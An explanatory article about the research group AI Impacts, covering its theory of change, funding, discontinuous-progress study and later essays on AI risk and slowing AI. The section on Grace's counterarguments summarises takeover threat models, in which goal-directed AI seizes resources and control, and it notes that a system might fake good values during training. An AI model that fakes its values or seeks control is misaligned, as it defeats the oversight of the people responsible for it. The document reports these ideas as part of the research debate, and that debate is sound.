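# AI Impacts and its theory of change: neutral evidence to inform decisions about advanced AI

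## What AI Impacts is and whose decisions it set out to inform

AI Impacts is a small research group in Berkeley, California, that tries to work out when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive and what will follow. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded it in 2014. The group collects evidence and publishes what it suggests online for other people to use. Its best-known work is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which Grace ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts, the write-up of the first survey was the 16th most discussed journal article of 2017.

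A theory of change is an account of how an organisation's work should produce the results it wants. A charity that hands out malaria nets, for example, expects the nets to keep mosquitoes off sleeping children, so that fewer children fall ill. AI Impacts' theory of change has more steps because the group produces information, which does good only if it leads somebody to act differently. The group therefore looks for decision-relevant questions, meaning those whose answers would change which action is best for someone.

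Many of its questions concern human-level AI, which roughly means AI that can do everything a human can do, though exact definitions differ between studies. Estimates of when such AI will arrive are called AI timelines.

### Origins in a ranking of good causes

AI Impacts traces its beginnings to an experiment in which its founders used structured arguments and repeated rounds of discussion to judge which philanthropic causes deserved priority. That question is central to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and AI Impacts considers itself part of the movement.

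AI risk was one candidate cause among others until the founders noticed how little anyone had researched or documented the considerations behind it. Many decisions depended on those considerations, including the founders' own, and there seemed to be plenty of feasible projects that would help, so they narrowed the project to AI. They also replaced the structured arguments, which they had found "fragile", with what they called a "knowledge web". The old format was probably fragile because a long argument fails if one premise fails. In a web of pages, each on its own question, an author can correct one page without having to change most of the others.

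AI Impacts had an improved website by January 2015. In *An improved "AI Impacts" website*, Muehlhauser (2015) explained that a donor had given money specifically for the improvements to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Christiano often collaborated with MIRI at the time, and Grace worked there part-time. Christiano later moved to the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit in the field, while Grace stayed at AI Impacts.

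### Purpose and audiences

AI Impacts says it aims to "improve our understanding of the likely impacts of human-level artificial intelligence", because it judged public discussion of the subject to be "highly fragmented and of limited credibility". People who worried about AI, built it or funded it were relying on scattered arguments that nobody had compared. In October 2022, Grace rewrote the text for the group's new wiki and softened "limited credibility" to "mixed credibility". That seems fair, given how many more people had begun to study the topic by then.

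The group names three audiences: researchers whose work relates to AI, philanthropists who fund such research, and policy-makers whose decisions may depend on what they expect from AI. It hopes that better evidence will help them estimate what society gains from investment in AI, find neglected research areas and improve policy. It also hopes to channel public interest in AI productively, but it does not list the general public as an audience. It does not list the executives of AI companies either, though they arguably make the most consequential decisions.

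AI Impacts' sample questions cover AI timelines, how fast AI will develop once it nears human level, how much warning people will get before disruptive change, and what goals human-level AI will tend to pursue. Another asks whether anyone can say anything meaningful about how today's choices affect long-term outcomes. If nobody can, answers to the other questions are much less useful, since nobody could act on them with the far future in mind. The group lists this question as open, although its whole plan depends on the answer being yes.

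AI Impacts prioritizes topics where it thinks the stakes are highest, such as existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### From a question to a decision

*The AI Impacts Blog* (Grace, 2015), the post that opened the group's blog, gives the clearest early account of how the work is meant to be useful. The argument has two premises. The first is that the details of AI's arrival matter. For example, having seven years to prepare is very different from having seventy, and a transition that takes a week is very different from one that takes a decade. The second is that existing data and reasoning can substantially improve people's guesses about those details. The plan needs both premises, because the research would be of no use if the details didn't affect what anyone should do, or if no evidence bore on them.

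Given the premises, the work starts with a question too big to answer directly. Grace's example is whether AI will pass human level in a sudden spurt or by small increments. The researcher breaks this into narrower questions, such as whether AI software often makes sudden jumps, when any technology makes them, and why explosives made one when nuclear weapons arrived. The last question is about history, so the researcher can consult records. Each answer then shifts the odds on the broader question it came from.

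The group's early work on computer hardware followed the same pattern. In its project summary on the Future of Life Institute's page *AI Impacts* (2023), about a 2015 grant, the group says it had estimated the brain's computing performance in traversed edges per second, a measure that engineers use to rank supercomputers. Researchers can use this shared measure to estimate when hardware will be able to match what a brain does, given the right software, and that estimate bears on AI timelines.

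The group then publishes its work on a site that Grace described as something like a short encyclopedia of AI forecasting, with pages the group would revise as new investigations and debates appeared. AI Impacts also says the pages should refer explicitly to outstanding disagreements, so that readers who reject a conclusion can find the step they disagree with.

The last step is for readers to use the evidence in their decisions. Suppose a philanthropist has to choose between scholarships for students who will be useful in fifteen years and salaries for researchers who can start now. The philanthropist has good reason to fund the scholarships if they expect human-level AI in seventy years, but almost none if they expect it in seven. Evidence that changes their forecast from one to the other would therefore also change what they fund. Grace also wanted to inform the choice of whether to work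 on AI at all, rather than on "other pressing issues in the world". This continues the earlier project of ranking causes, so an honest finding could direct money away from AI.

AI Impacts controls its research up to publication but has little control over what happens afterwards. Its 2015 plan for reaching readers was thin, consisting of research pages, a blog for the most interesting findings, and feeds people could subscribe to. Grace later argued more fully that such research can do more good than direct efforts to reduce AI risk, but that argument also depends on readers changing their minds.

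### Home and funders

Contributors to the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, describe AI Impacts as a nonprofit organisation, but in practice it operates inside MIRI. AI Impacts asks donors to make their cheques payable to MIRI and write "For AI Impacts" on the memo line. Its office space has also come from the same community. In early 2023 AI Impacts (2023) thanked FAR, an AI safety organisation, for arranging its office space, and Lightcone, which builds infrastructure for that community, for hosting the team over the previous year and a half. These ties give the group easy access to readers in that community, but they also give outsiders a reason to ask whether its evidence is neutral.

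In July 2015 AI Impacts announced two small grants, one of $8,700 from the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, and one from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Two larger funders later supported it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism now called Coefficient Giving, has made six grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises wealthy donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make, has included AI Impacts in six rounds of recommendations.

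| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Humanity Institute | $8,700 |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute | $49,310 |
| December 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $32,000 |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | $100,000 |
| Late 2019 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $70,000 |
| First half of 2020 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $60,000 |
| November 2020 | Open Philanthropy | $50,000 |
| First half of 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $303,000 |
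| June 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $364,893 |
| Second half of 2022 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $546,000 |
| August 2023 | Open Philanthropy, for the ESPAI | $345,000 |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy, over two years | $620,000 |
| Second half of 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $341,000 |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $351,000 |

These grants add up to about $3.2 million, of which about $370,000 came before 2021 and about $2.5 million between 2021 and 2023. The sum for the second half of 2023 includes $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute. The EA Forum's *AI Impacts (Organisation)* also lists $75,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. The total excludes that amount and any gifts from private donors.

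Most of the money traces back to Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz provided $239,000 of the 2026 sum, and his foundation, Good Ventures, lists Open Philanthropy's survey grant among its own.

The FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, was going to pay for the 2022 survey, but the exchange collapsed and the grant never arrived. Stewart and Grace (2022) asked whether anyone else would like the moral credit for paying the participants, at a cost of around $30,000.

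### Size and present state

AI Impacts was at its largest at the end of 2022. In their review of that year, Stewart and Grace reported growth from two full-time staff to seven, including one researcher whose hiring was not quite complete. More than 250 people had applied for the new posts. Six interns also spent the summer on projects such as international coordination and case studies of how people had reduced other risks. Grace and Rick Korzekwa traded some duties. Korzekwa became director and ran the organisation, while Grace became lead researcher and kept a veto.

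In the same review, AI Impacts appealed for money. It had about $662,000, enough for five to eight months, which implies spending of $83,000 to $132,000 a month. It wanted another $395,000 to $895,000 to get through 2023. By the middle of that year, it was "still seeking funding for 2023 and 2024" (AI Impacts, 2023). It did receive grants, but excluding the survey money they totaled $961,000, and Open Philanthropy had spread its share over two years. A team of seven would have spent the total in a year or less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund then recommended no funding for the group in 2024 or 2025. A shortage of money may well explain why the team shrank, though staff leave small nonprofits for many reasons.

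AI Impacts has shrunk a great deal. As of November 2026 it lists one researcher, Grace, and two people in support roles, one of them a freelance contractor. Korzekwa and all four researchers who joined in 2022 are now listed as past contributors. The group names no director, but Grace is presumably in charge, as co-founder and lead researcher.

AI Impacts still publishes, but slowly. Its blog carried a reanalysis of the 2023 survey in December 2024 and then nothing until 31 October 2025, when Grace answered common questions about the survey's methods. That was still the newest post in mid-April 2026. In it, Grace described the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon", ten months after the end of 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gave a fuller account of the 2023 survey in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* and reported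 the predictions of 2,778 researchers.

Blog posts are an imperfect measure of a group that set out to keep improving existing pages, and Stewart and Grace warned in 2022 that its output was harder to measure than an ordinary research institute's. But one researcher cannot maintain an encyclopedia as fast as seven people can. The $351,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2026 would have funded the 2022 team for about three or four months, but it should last a group of the present size considerably longer.

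## Why understanding might beat intervening, and how questions were chosen

In March 2022, when AI Impacts was about to start hiring, Grace (2022) explained to potential applicants on the group's blog why she thought it was the best place for her own work. She called the post personal rather than official, but it makes a fuller case for the research than the group's official pages do.

Her argument is about what one more person should do, given what everyone else is already doing. She divided work on AI risk into two broad kinds. Intervening means acting directly to lower the risk, for example through technical safety research or governance work. Understanding the situation means finding out what will happen with AI and how it will affect society. She guessed that one more person with general skills would do more good by adding to understanding than by joining the best intervention she knew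 of. She wavered over whether adding to understanding was better or only almost as good, but she was fairly confident that it was better for a good share of people.

### The argument, premise by premise

Grace started from the view that AI risk is among the most valuable problems to work on. She found it plausible, though not clear, that advanced AI threatens human survival, and she knew of no other risk as serious. She thought that even finding the danger to be small would be useful, because it would free many capable people for other work.

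She also thought that people understood the situation poorly, based mostly on conversations. People who worked on AI risk often told her they didn't understand it well. They disagreed about the basic scenario, and their explanations of how AI would cause extinction varied from person to person and year to year.

Some common assumptions also seemed to fail when she checked them, such as the assumption that AI passes quickly from the level of a mediocre human to beyond the best. In *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 podcast interview, Filan went through the group's figures with her. AI took about 38 years to get from beginner to top human level at draughts, 30 at chess, 30 at Go and 21 at StarCraft, a strategy video game, but only about three at classifying images. These figures are enough to show that the assumption doesn't hold as a general rule, though four of the five tasks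 are games, so they are weak evidence of how fast AI will cross the human range in, say, scientific research.

Grace thought that people mostly learn the wrong things from intervening. Someone who tries to get AI companies to collaborate will learn how people at those companies make decisions, but not whether collaboration would make the future go better. She compared this to a driver who studies the steering wheel and forgets the fog on the road. She allowed for exceptions in technical work, such as research on mesa-optimization (the possibility that training produces a system with a goal of its own), which came from an organisation that mostly intervenes.

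The group's theory of change depends most on the premise that answers to its questions would change which intervention is best. Grace gave examples off the top of her head, including one about timelines.

| Advanced AI is | Work that Grace thought this would favour |
|---|---|
| 5 years away | Planning what specific actors should do in a world much like today's, and talking to them; aligning systems much like current ones |
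| 20 years away | More basic and time-consuming alignment research; building a movement; relationships with institutions rather than individuals |
| 100 years away | Still more basic alignment research; risks from narrower AI and other nearer technologies; better institutions for handling such risks in general |

The premise looks right for large differences, like the one that led the philanthropist to choose between funding scholarships and salaries. But alignment research appears in every row and only its style changes, so a study that moved someone's estimate from 20 years to 30 would probably change little. The research has to shift beliefs a lot, or move them across some threshold, to change what people do.

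Grace then argued that understanding was neglected. She guessed that ten to a hundred times as much labour went into intervening, but said she hadn't measured this carefully. Even an accurate ratio wouldn't show that the split was wrong, since a building site needs far more builders than surveyors, and Grace admitted she didn't know the right split. She gave better support for her claim when she mentioned that AI Impacts had written down about a hundred projects it could do, and that people with money or influence, such as Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, were asking for help in assessing the situation.

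Her last main premise is that one person's year of research might redirect much more than one person-year of other people's time or money. She thought the chance of this was high enough to make research a good bet, but gave no figure.

### Science before strategy

Grace avoided calling this kind of research "AI strategy", though many people would. To her, strategy means deciding what to do, which makes it similar to engineering, while science comes earlier and means "just figuring out what the world is like". She worried that people who think of themselves as strategists skip the science.

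Grace's example was an AI arms race. A strategist might ask how bad it would be for the other side to win and impose its values on the future. Asking this means assuming that the situation is an arms race, that the competitors that matter are countries, and that the first country to develop the technology could impose its values. She wanted people to check those assumptions before building plans on them, but conceded that skipping the checks may be fine for someone in enough of a hurry.

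### How much a study has to change

A calculation with illustrative numbers, which don't come from Grace or AI Impacts, shows how much the multiplier matters. Suppose a researcher spends one year on a study that might move 20 person-years of other people's work to uses that are 50% more valuable. If the study succeeds, the gain is 20 × 0.5 = 10 person-years of ordinary work, compared with the one person-year the researcher would have contributed by intervening instead.

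- At a 5% chance of success, the study returns 0.5 person-years on average, half of what intervening would have.
- At 10% it returns 1 and breaks even.
- At 20% it returns 2.

So research can beat intervening even if it rarely succeeds, as long as there is plenty of work for it to redirect. How often it must succeed depends heavily on Grace's unmeasured ratio. If intervening gets only ten times as much labour as understanding, each person-year of research can improve, on average, ten person-years of that year's work, and the break-even chance rises to 20%. If the ratio is a hundred, the break-even chance falls to 2%. Effects that last for several years would lower both figures.

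Mistakes would raise the odds of success that research needs to beat intervening. Suppose the study has a 20% chance of making those 20 person-years 50% more valuable, but a 10% chance of making them 50% less valuable. The average return falls from 2 person-years to 1, which is no better than intervening. Research that people act on therefore has to be right much more often than it is wrong.

### Too uncertain, or too late

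Grace argued that hardly anyone had tried to predict the future of AI. This was her main reply to the objection that the task is too hard to yield answers precise enough to influence anyone. In the interview *How well can we actually predict the future* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), she said that most past predictions about AI were numbers someone had made up on a single occasion, and that people saw these fail and concluded the task was hopeless. She contrasted this with climate change, which many scientists have studied for decades, though she considered it less severe and arguably easier to understand.

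She also thought that people forget how much they can predict. Anyone can say roughly what Oxford's climate will be like in five years, but nobody puts that in a forecasting tournament because it is too easy. Parts of AI may be similarly predictable. Chess programs improved so steadily for decades that people could have predicted well in advance when they would beat the best humans.

Her position in 2018 weakens the reply somewhat. She told Wiblin that she was "pretty agnostic" about when human-level AI would arrive, and about as uninformed as someone who didn't research the subject. The group had gathered evidence on pieces of the problem, such as the price of computing, but had not yet combined it into an estimate. Several years of work on small questions can therefore leave the large one unanswered, though two people with more time, or two hundred people, might still answer it.

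Grace had another reply, which doesn't depend on precise answers. She imagined someone walking down a dark corridor towards either a dragon or a cliff. Even a little light helps, and she would want it even if somebody had shown that the best plan was the same for both. Someone who can see will also make better small choices once the fight or the climb begins, so understanding helps people carry out an intervention as well as choose one. This is plausible, but it makes the research harder to evaluate, because when the benefit is many small improvements, nobody can point to a particular decision that the research changed.

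Grace's best response to the worry that answers might arrive too late was to work fast. She told Wiblin that she would hesitate to spend three years on a project when two weeks might give her a rough idea. She also encountered the opposite worry, common among machine learning researchers, that nobody can usefully act on something 20 years away. She agreed that people rarely try, but thought that acting early was worth trying because the stakes were so high. She had studied the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to keep findings about nuclear chain reactions secret before the first atomic bomb, and judged that his secrecy plausibly helped, though its effect was hard to establish.

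### From large questions to small ones

AI Impacts last updated its list of key questions in December 2020, before it turned towards risk arguments and slowdown. The list has seven main entries, which include the sample questions about timelines, speed near human level, warning and long-term effects. The list also covers what type and degree of risk advanced AI will pose, how people will build it, and what society will look like afterwards. Another entry covers what early systems will be like, including their algorithms, their price and whether they will be agents that pursue goals.

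Grace described these questions, and the smaller ones the researchers derive from them, as a set of trees, with the important, hard questions at the root and the tractable ones at the leaves. Each page should open with its conclusion and then give the reasoning, often drawing on the conclusions of other pages. Answers to the tractable questions are of little use alone. Grace told Filan that facts about cotton gins, for example, mostly help readers who are trying to answer the larger questions themselves. She also said in 2022 that many of the trees were very incomplete.

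To choose projects, the staff kept a large spreadsheet of every idea that seemed relevant. In one serious round of selection, each person scored the projects by how useful they would be and how well equipped the group was to do them. The staff then debated the ones they had scored differently. They also took into account promises to other people and requests from funders. Grace thought a small question was important if its answer could change the group's considered view of a larger one.

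Several preferences followed from this:

- **Reusable evidence.** Grace preferred new data, or a clearly stated consideration, to a general discussion that ends in the author's opinion. A reader who distrusts her judgment can still use a fact about cotton gins.
- **Real uncertainty.** The group favoured questions whose answers it didn't know, in keeping with its aim of being an unbiased source.
- **Short estimates.** Researchers were supposed to look for questions that a day's work and a rough calculation could clarify, and to go deeper only where that was worthwhile.

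On the last of these, Grace wrote that "we usually fail at this so far", because investigations tended to grow into large clusters of pages before any went online. She considered long projects a failure. This matters because her reply about lateness only works if projects stay short.

Breaking questions down can also lead researchers far from the original question. In 2018 Grace told Wiblin that her colleague Tegan McCaslin was working out how smart pigeons are, and added that she had forgotten how this related to anything.

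### A branch from root to leaf

The group's work on takeoff speed is a full example of its method. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. One underlying question is whether AI progress will jump as AI nears human level. AI Impacts calls such a jump a discontinuity, meaning progress far above what people would expect from the earlier trend, and measures it by how many years early the progress arrives.

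Whether AI progress makes a large jump around the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change what people should do. AI Impacts argued in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) that one party could probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else only if there were such a jump, because otherwise its rivals would have AI that was nearly as good. A jump would also make extrapolating current trends less useful and preparing for surprises more useful.

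#### Are jumps common in technology?

To get a baseline, the researchers looked at other technologies. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, they collected around ninety suggestions of possible jumps from Facebook, Quora, image searches for abrupt graphs, and a public bounty. According to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*, the bounty paid $50 to $500 for a strong example. The researchers then looked for measures with usable historical data and, for each point in a trend, calculated:

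discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the last value

Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that 200-unit rise equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses the logarithm of the value. The researchers called a jump of at least 100 years "large". They called it "robust" if one of them judged that it clearly broke with an established trend, rather than just departing from a line fitted to sparse or noisy data.

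AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in April 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas.

| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Robust jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

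Nuclear weapons caused the most famous of these jumps, worth about 7,000 years of progress in explosive power per unit of weight. The first non-stop transatlantic flight put the speed of carrying a military payload over the ocean 351 years ahead of trend. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition up to 2012, had a jump of ten years or more, though the researchers had only two years of earlier data for image recognition.

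Judgment affects the counts. The steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a steeper, hyperbolic curve, which also fits the data. The researchers still counted it among the ten robust events.

#### What the result means for AI

The study shows that large jumps happen in more than one kind of technology, but it can't give the probability of one in AI. The researchers deliberately picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they describe their figures as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends.

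About 32% of the trends had a large, robust jump at some point in their history, but the question about AI concerns one particular stretch of progress. Grace pointed out to Filan that a jump at a given level is much less likely than a jump somewhere. Such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in an average trend, which is a better guide than the 32% figure. The average trend had 0.001 of them a year, or roughly a 1% chance in any decade. The 14% figure isn't negligible, and it seems more relevant than the yearly rate if AI crosses many levels of ability in a few years.

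Of the 39 large jumps in the study, 32 were in features that people value but that aren't the product's main purpose, such as the size of ships. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had no large jumps. Human-level AI sounds more like a measure of how well a product does its main job, which is some reason to expect smoother progress, though six trends are very few.

But measuring jumps in years of progress makes them hard to find in a fast-moving field. In 2018 Grace told Wiblin that the computing power used to train headline AI systems had been doubling every 3.5 months. At that rate, a ten-year jump would require a sudden increase of roughly 20 billion times. A sudden hundredfold increase would shock everyone but count as less than two years of progress.

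Smooth progress up to human level also doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. AI that speeds up AI research could produce a rapid series of steps, none of them large by itself. Grace told Filan that such a strong feedback loop would be so unusual that she wouldn't dismiss it just because other technologies rarely jump. The study is mainly evidence about whether the loop would start abruptly or build up gradually.

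#### Did penicillin cause a jump?

One of the most specific questions under this study is whether penicillin caused a jump in syphilis trends. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no jump of ten years or more in American deaths or cases, though the drug seems a good candidate because doctors generally credit it with a steep fall in the disease in the 1940s.

The largest departure from the trend in deaths came around 1940 and equaled five years of progress. Even in June 1942, there was only enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients. The researchers found it strange that deaths had started to fall before the drug was available, and said they might have misunderstood something. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the largest single change equaled only four years of progress. The researchers had no case numbers from before 1941, so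 the earlier trend was very short.

Penicillin's main advantage over the older treatment, arsenic and bismuth, was that patients could tolerate it. The older treatment reportedly cured more than 90% of those who finished it, but it took about a year and could be toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough. Penicillin took about eight days. The researchers had no good way to measure how tolerability had changed over time. They guessed that penicillin wasn't a large jump, because the arsenic drugs had been a huge improvement on mercury only a few decades earlier.

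*Penicillin and syphilis* (Grace, 2015) was a first look at the question, published in February 2015, five years before the full page. The extra work made the answer more reliable but can't have helped much with the larger question. If penicillin supplied two of the 38 trends, one for deaths and one for cases, leaving both out would raise the share of trends with a large, robust jump only from 32% to 33%.

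#### Back at the root

AI Impacts should then have used the findings to update its answers to the broader questions higher in the tree, but it seems not to have completed the last step. It last updated its page on jumps near human-level AI in May 2020, six weeks after the study's last substantial update. The page still describes the base rate for large jumps as "extremely low" and says that the group has verified around five jumps of more than ten years. By then the study had found 88, of which 20 were robust. The page's count includes only "natural and desirable" measures, which may explain part of the gap.

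The group also finds the particular arguments for a jump in AI unconvincing, though it leaves the question open. One argument is that people could copy a single human-level system onto huge numbers of computers at once. The group replied that the copies would normally replace software that was only slightly worse, so copying can amplify a jump but not create one. The page's overall conclusion, unlike that reply, depends on the base rate, because the group asks for strong reasons to expect AI to be an exception, and the more common jumps are, the less exceptional AI has to be for a jump to be likely. A funder who read only this page would be more confident in gradual progress than the group's own data justified.

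## How the agenda moved from timelines and trends to risk arguments and slowdown

In AI Impacts' early years, its blog was mostly about when advanced AI would arrive and how suddenly. By 2023 it also covered whether people can hold back a technology and what the public thinks of AI. The yearly lists of posts in AI Impacts' *Sitemap* show this change.

| Year | Posts listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
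| 2015 | 27 | "Preliminary prices for human-level hardware"; "How AI timelines are estimated"; "Update on all the AI predictions" |
| 2017 | 7 | "When do ML Researchers Think Specific Tasks will be Automated?"; "Price performance Moore's Law seems slow" |
| 2022 | 8 | "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case"; "Let's think about slowing down AI" |
| 2023 | 23 | "What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?"; "The public supports regulating AI for safety" |
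| 2024 | 16 | "Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk"; "Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism" |

The blog is only part of the group's output. AI Impacts added 22 entries to its website in 2017, but the blog lists only seven posts for that year. The group moved its research pages to a wiki in early 2023. Blog posts also often give one author's opinion rather than the group's, so their titles are better evidence of what the staff wanted to discuss in public than of how they spent their time.

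### Gaps in the case for AI risk

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, set out the usual argument for AI risk and then looked for holes in it. The blog ran the essay in October. She had pieced the argument together from reading and many conversations, and it has three parts:

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Such systems are useful, training may produce them by accident, and a system with some goal-directedness may make itself more so.
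2. Their goals will probably lead to a future about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to specify good goals or reliably give a system any particular goal, and most goals provide a reason to seize resources.
3. Such systems would be able to take control of the future from humans, either rapidly or by slowly accumulating power.

The argument needs all three parts. *Cruxes in Katja Grace’s Counterarguments* rates each of them as likely, but adds that a change of mind about any one would change its author's overall view of the risk. As a made-up example, someone who gives each part an 80% chance, assuming the earlier parts hold, should give the whole argument about a 51% chance. At 60% each, the total falls to 22%, so an objection can matter a good deal even if it only makes a part less likely.

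One of Grace's sixteen objections is that "goal-directed" may change meaning partway through the argument. The danger comes from a utility maximizer, a system that always does whatever scores highest on one fixed measure of how good outcomes are, because gaining control of nearly everything would usually help it score higher. But a system could tidy a house reliably by following a huge number of if-then rules, without looking for new ways to tidy or for more power. If maximizers tend to cause damage, buyers have a reason to prefer milder systems.

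Grace also thought AI's values might end up close enough to human ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that human value is fragile, because a future designed without regard for boredom, for example, could be nearly worthless. Grace replied that AI trained on many examples doesn't tend to make that kind of mistake, and that image generators almost never leave the nose off a face. She acknowledged that a system might fake good values during training, in which case its real ones could be almost anything. The comparison with faces is also a bit generous, since nobody can check an AI's values at a glance the way they can check a face.

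Several objections concern whether superhuman intelligence would be enough to overpower humanity. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean, because most of a person's power comes from what their society has built. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann's help. Grace's last objection is that the argument proves too much. Corporations also pursue goals that differ from humanity's, with abilities no individual has, and people don't generally expect them to end the world.

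Grace described how the world might look if each objection were right, so some of the objections can be checked. In one sketch, customers mostly want systems like the early GPT models, which transform an input without trying to achieve anything. That sketch no longer fits well. In a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees, Dawn Song of Meta wrote that frontier AI agents can now find and exploit flaws in real software. Her comment doesn't settle whether such agents behave like utility maximizers, so the objection about the meaning of "goal-directed" still stands.

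Grace concluded that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", but she couldn't see how anyone would come to think it overwhelmingly likely. She hadn't yet reviewed other people's arguments, and she presented the essay as a step towards reference pages on the subject.

### The case for considering a slowdown

Two months later, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) asked why people who feared extinction from AI had given so little thought to slowing it down. She counted three things as slowdown: reducing the speed of AI progress in general, moving effort from riskier to safer work, and halting some kinds of work until people could be confident the work was safe.

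In her experience, people around her were enthusiastic about tackling the huge difficulties of alignment but treated the difficulties of slowing down AI as a reason to stop thinking about it. Some of their reasons were strategic, such as fear of losing an arms race or of alienating friends at AI companies. She also suspected that some people hoped advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, and that some disliked siding with the Luddites. The phrase "slow down AI" also made people think of terrorism or an impossible world government, when it could mean AI companies agreeing on when to pause.

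#### Is it really an arms race?

The arms-race objection holds that if careful developers slow down, reckless ones will win. Grace tested it with some simple games. In the one that represents an arms race, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds gives up one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes the other's ten units. Whatever the other does, each player does better by building, though both would be better off if neither built.

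She then added a chance that any building at all destroys everything both players have. If the chance is 50%, a player can expect these payoffs:

| | The other player builds | The other player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Don't build** | −10 | 0 |

Now each player does best by copying the other, so restraint can last as long as both expect it to.

Grace's payoffs also imply thresholds that she didn't spell out. If the chance of destruction is below 45%, building is better whatever the rival does, and above 90% it is never better. She cited survey results in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity, which would make her game an ordinary arms race. But her payoffs were made up, and extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of building. If destruction costs 100 units instead of 10, the lower threshold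 falls from 45% to about 8%. The upper threshold stays at 90% because a second builder adds no danger in this game, so holding back while a rival builds achieves very little. The game is therefore a better argument for agreements between rivals than for one side stopping alone.

A more elaborate model gives one side a reason to hold back even if the other races. Each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. In Grace's example, AI that nobody has aligned has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into capabilities. The best response is still to put all one's effort into safety, because making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. Grace said that her models probably weren't very good and that small changes could reverse their results. She claimed only that racing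 isn't obviously right. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) argued more simply that AI differs from an ordinary arms race because the winner may be the AI itself.

#### Other objections

People also told Grace that worldwide coordination was hopeless. She replied that coordination often needs no treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, because people know it would be bad for them, and if AI is dangerous enough, good information could similarly deter developers from building it. This depends on developers believing in the danger, and many may not.

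She rejected the view that a delay of a year or two was pointless, arguing that each extra year gives the world eight billion more person-years and only a tiny fraction of them has to be spent on something useful. She wasn't worried that regulators understand too little about AI, because slowing a whole field takes less understanding than steering it. That is a fair point about speed, but clumsy rules could also slow safety research.

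Grace left one group of objections largely unanswered. Faster progress now might be smoother and bring fewer nasty surprises, and safety research might work better on more advanced systems, in which case any delay should come later. She found these ideas plausible, but knew of no decisive analysis and didn't attempt one. This is a large gap, because a slowdown that made AI more dangerous would be a mistake even if it were easy to arrange. She tentatively favored slowing AI in the near term, but mainly asked people to think about it.

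### Valuable technologies that people held back

Grace argued, in part, that restraint is common. She listed about ten kinds of technology that she guessed people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, though strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

AI Impacts studied such cases more carefully in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project defines a resisted technological temptation as a case where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would mostly fall on others. AI Impacts wanted to help predict how attitudes to dangerous AI might affect its development. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then put a standard set of questions to each case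 they chose. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at the group, completed three cases. The estimates below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

| Technology | Value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Political decisions, local opposition that became national, and accidents |
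| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during covid-19 | Ethics boards that get blamed for harm but little credit for benefits |

In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) roughly estimated that avoiding nuclear power costs tens of billions of dollars a year in some cases. AI Impacts later retitled the post "What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?"

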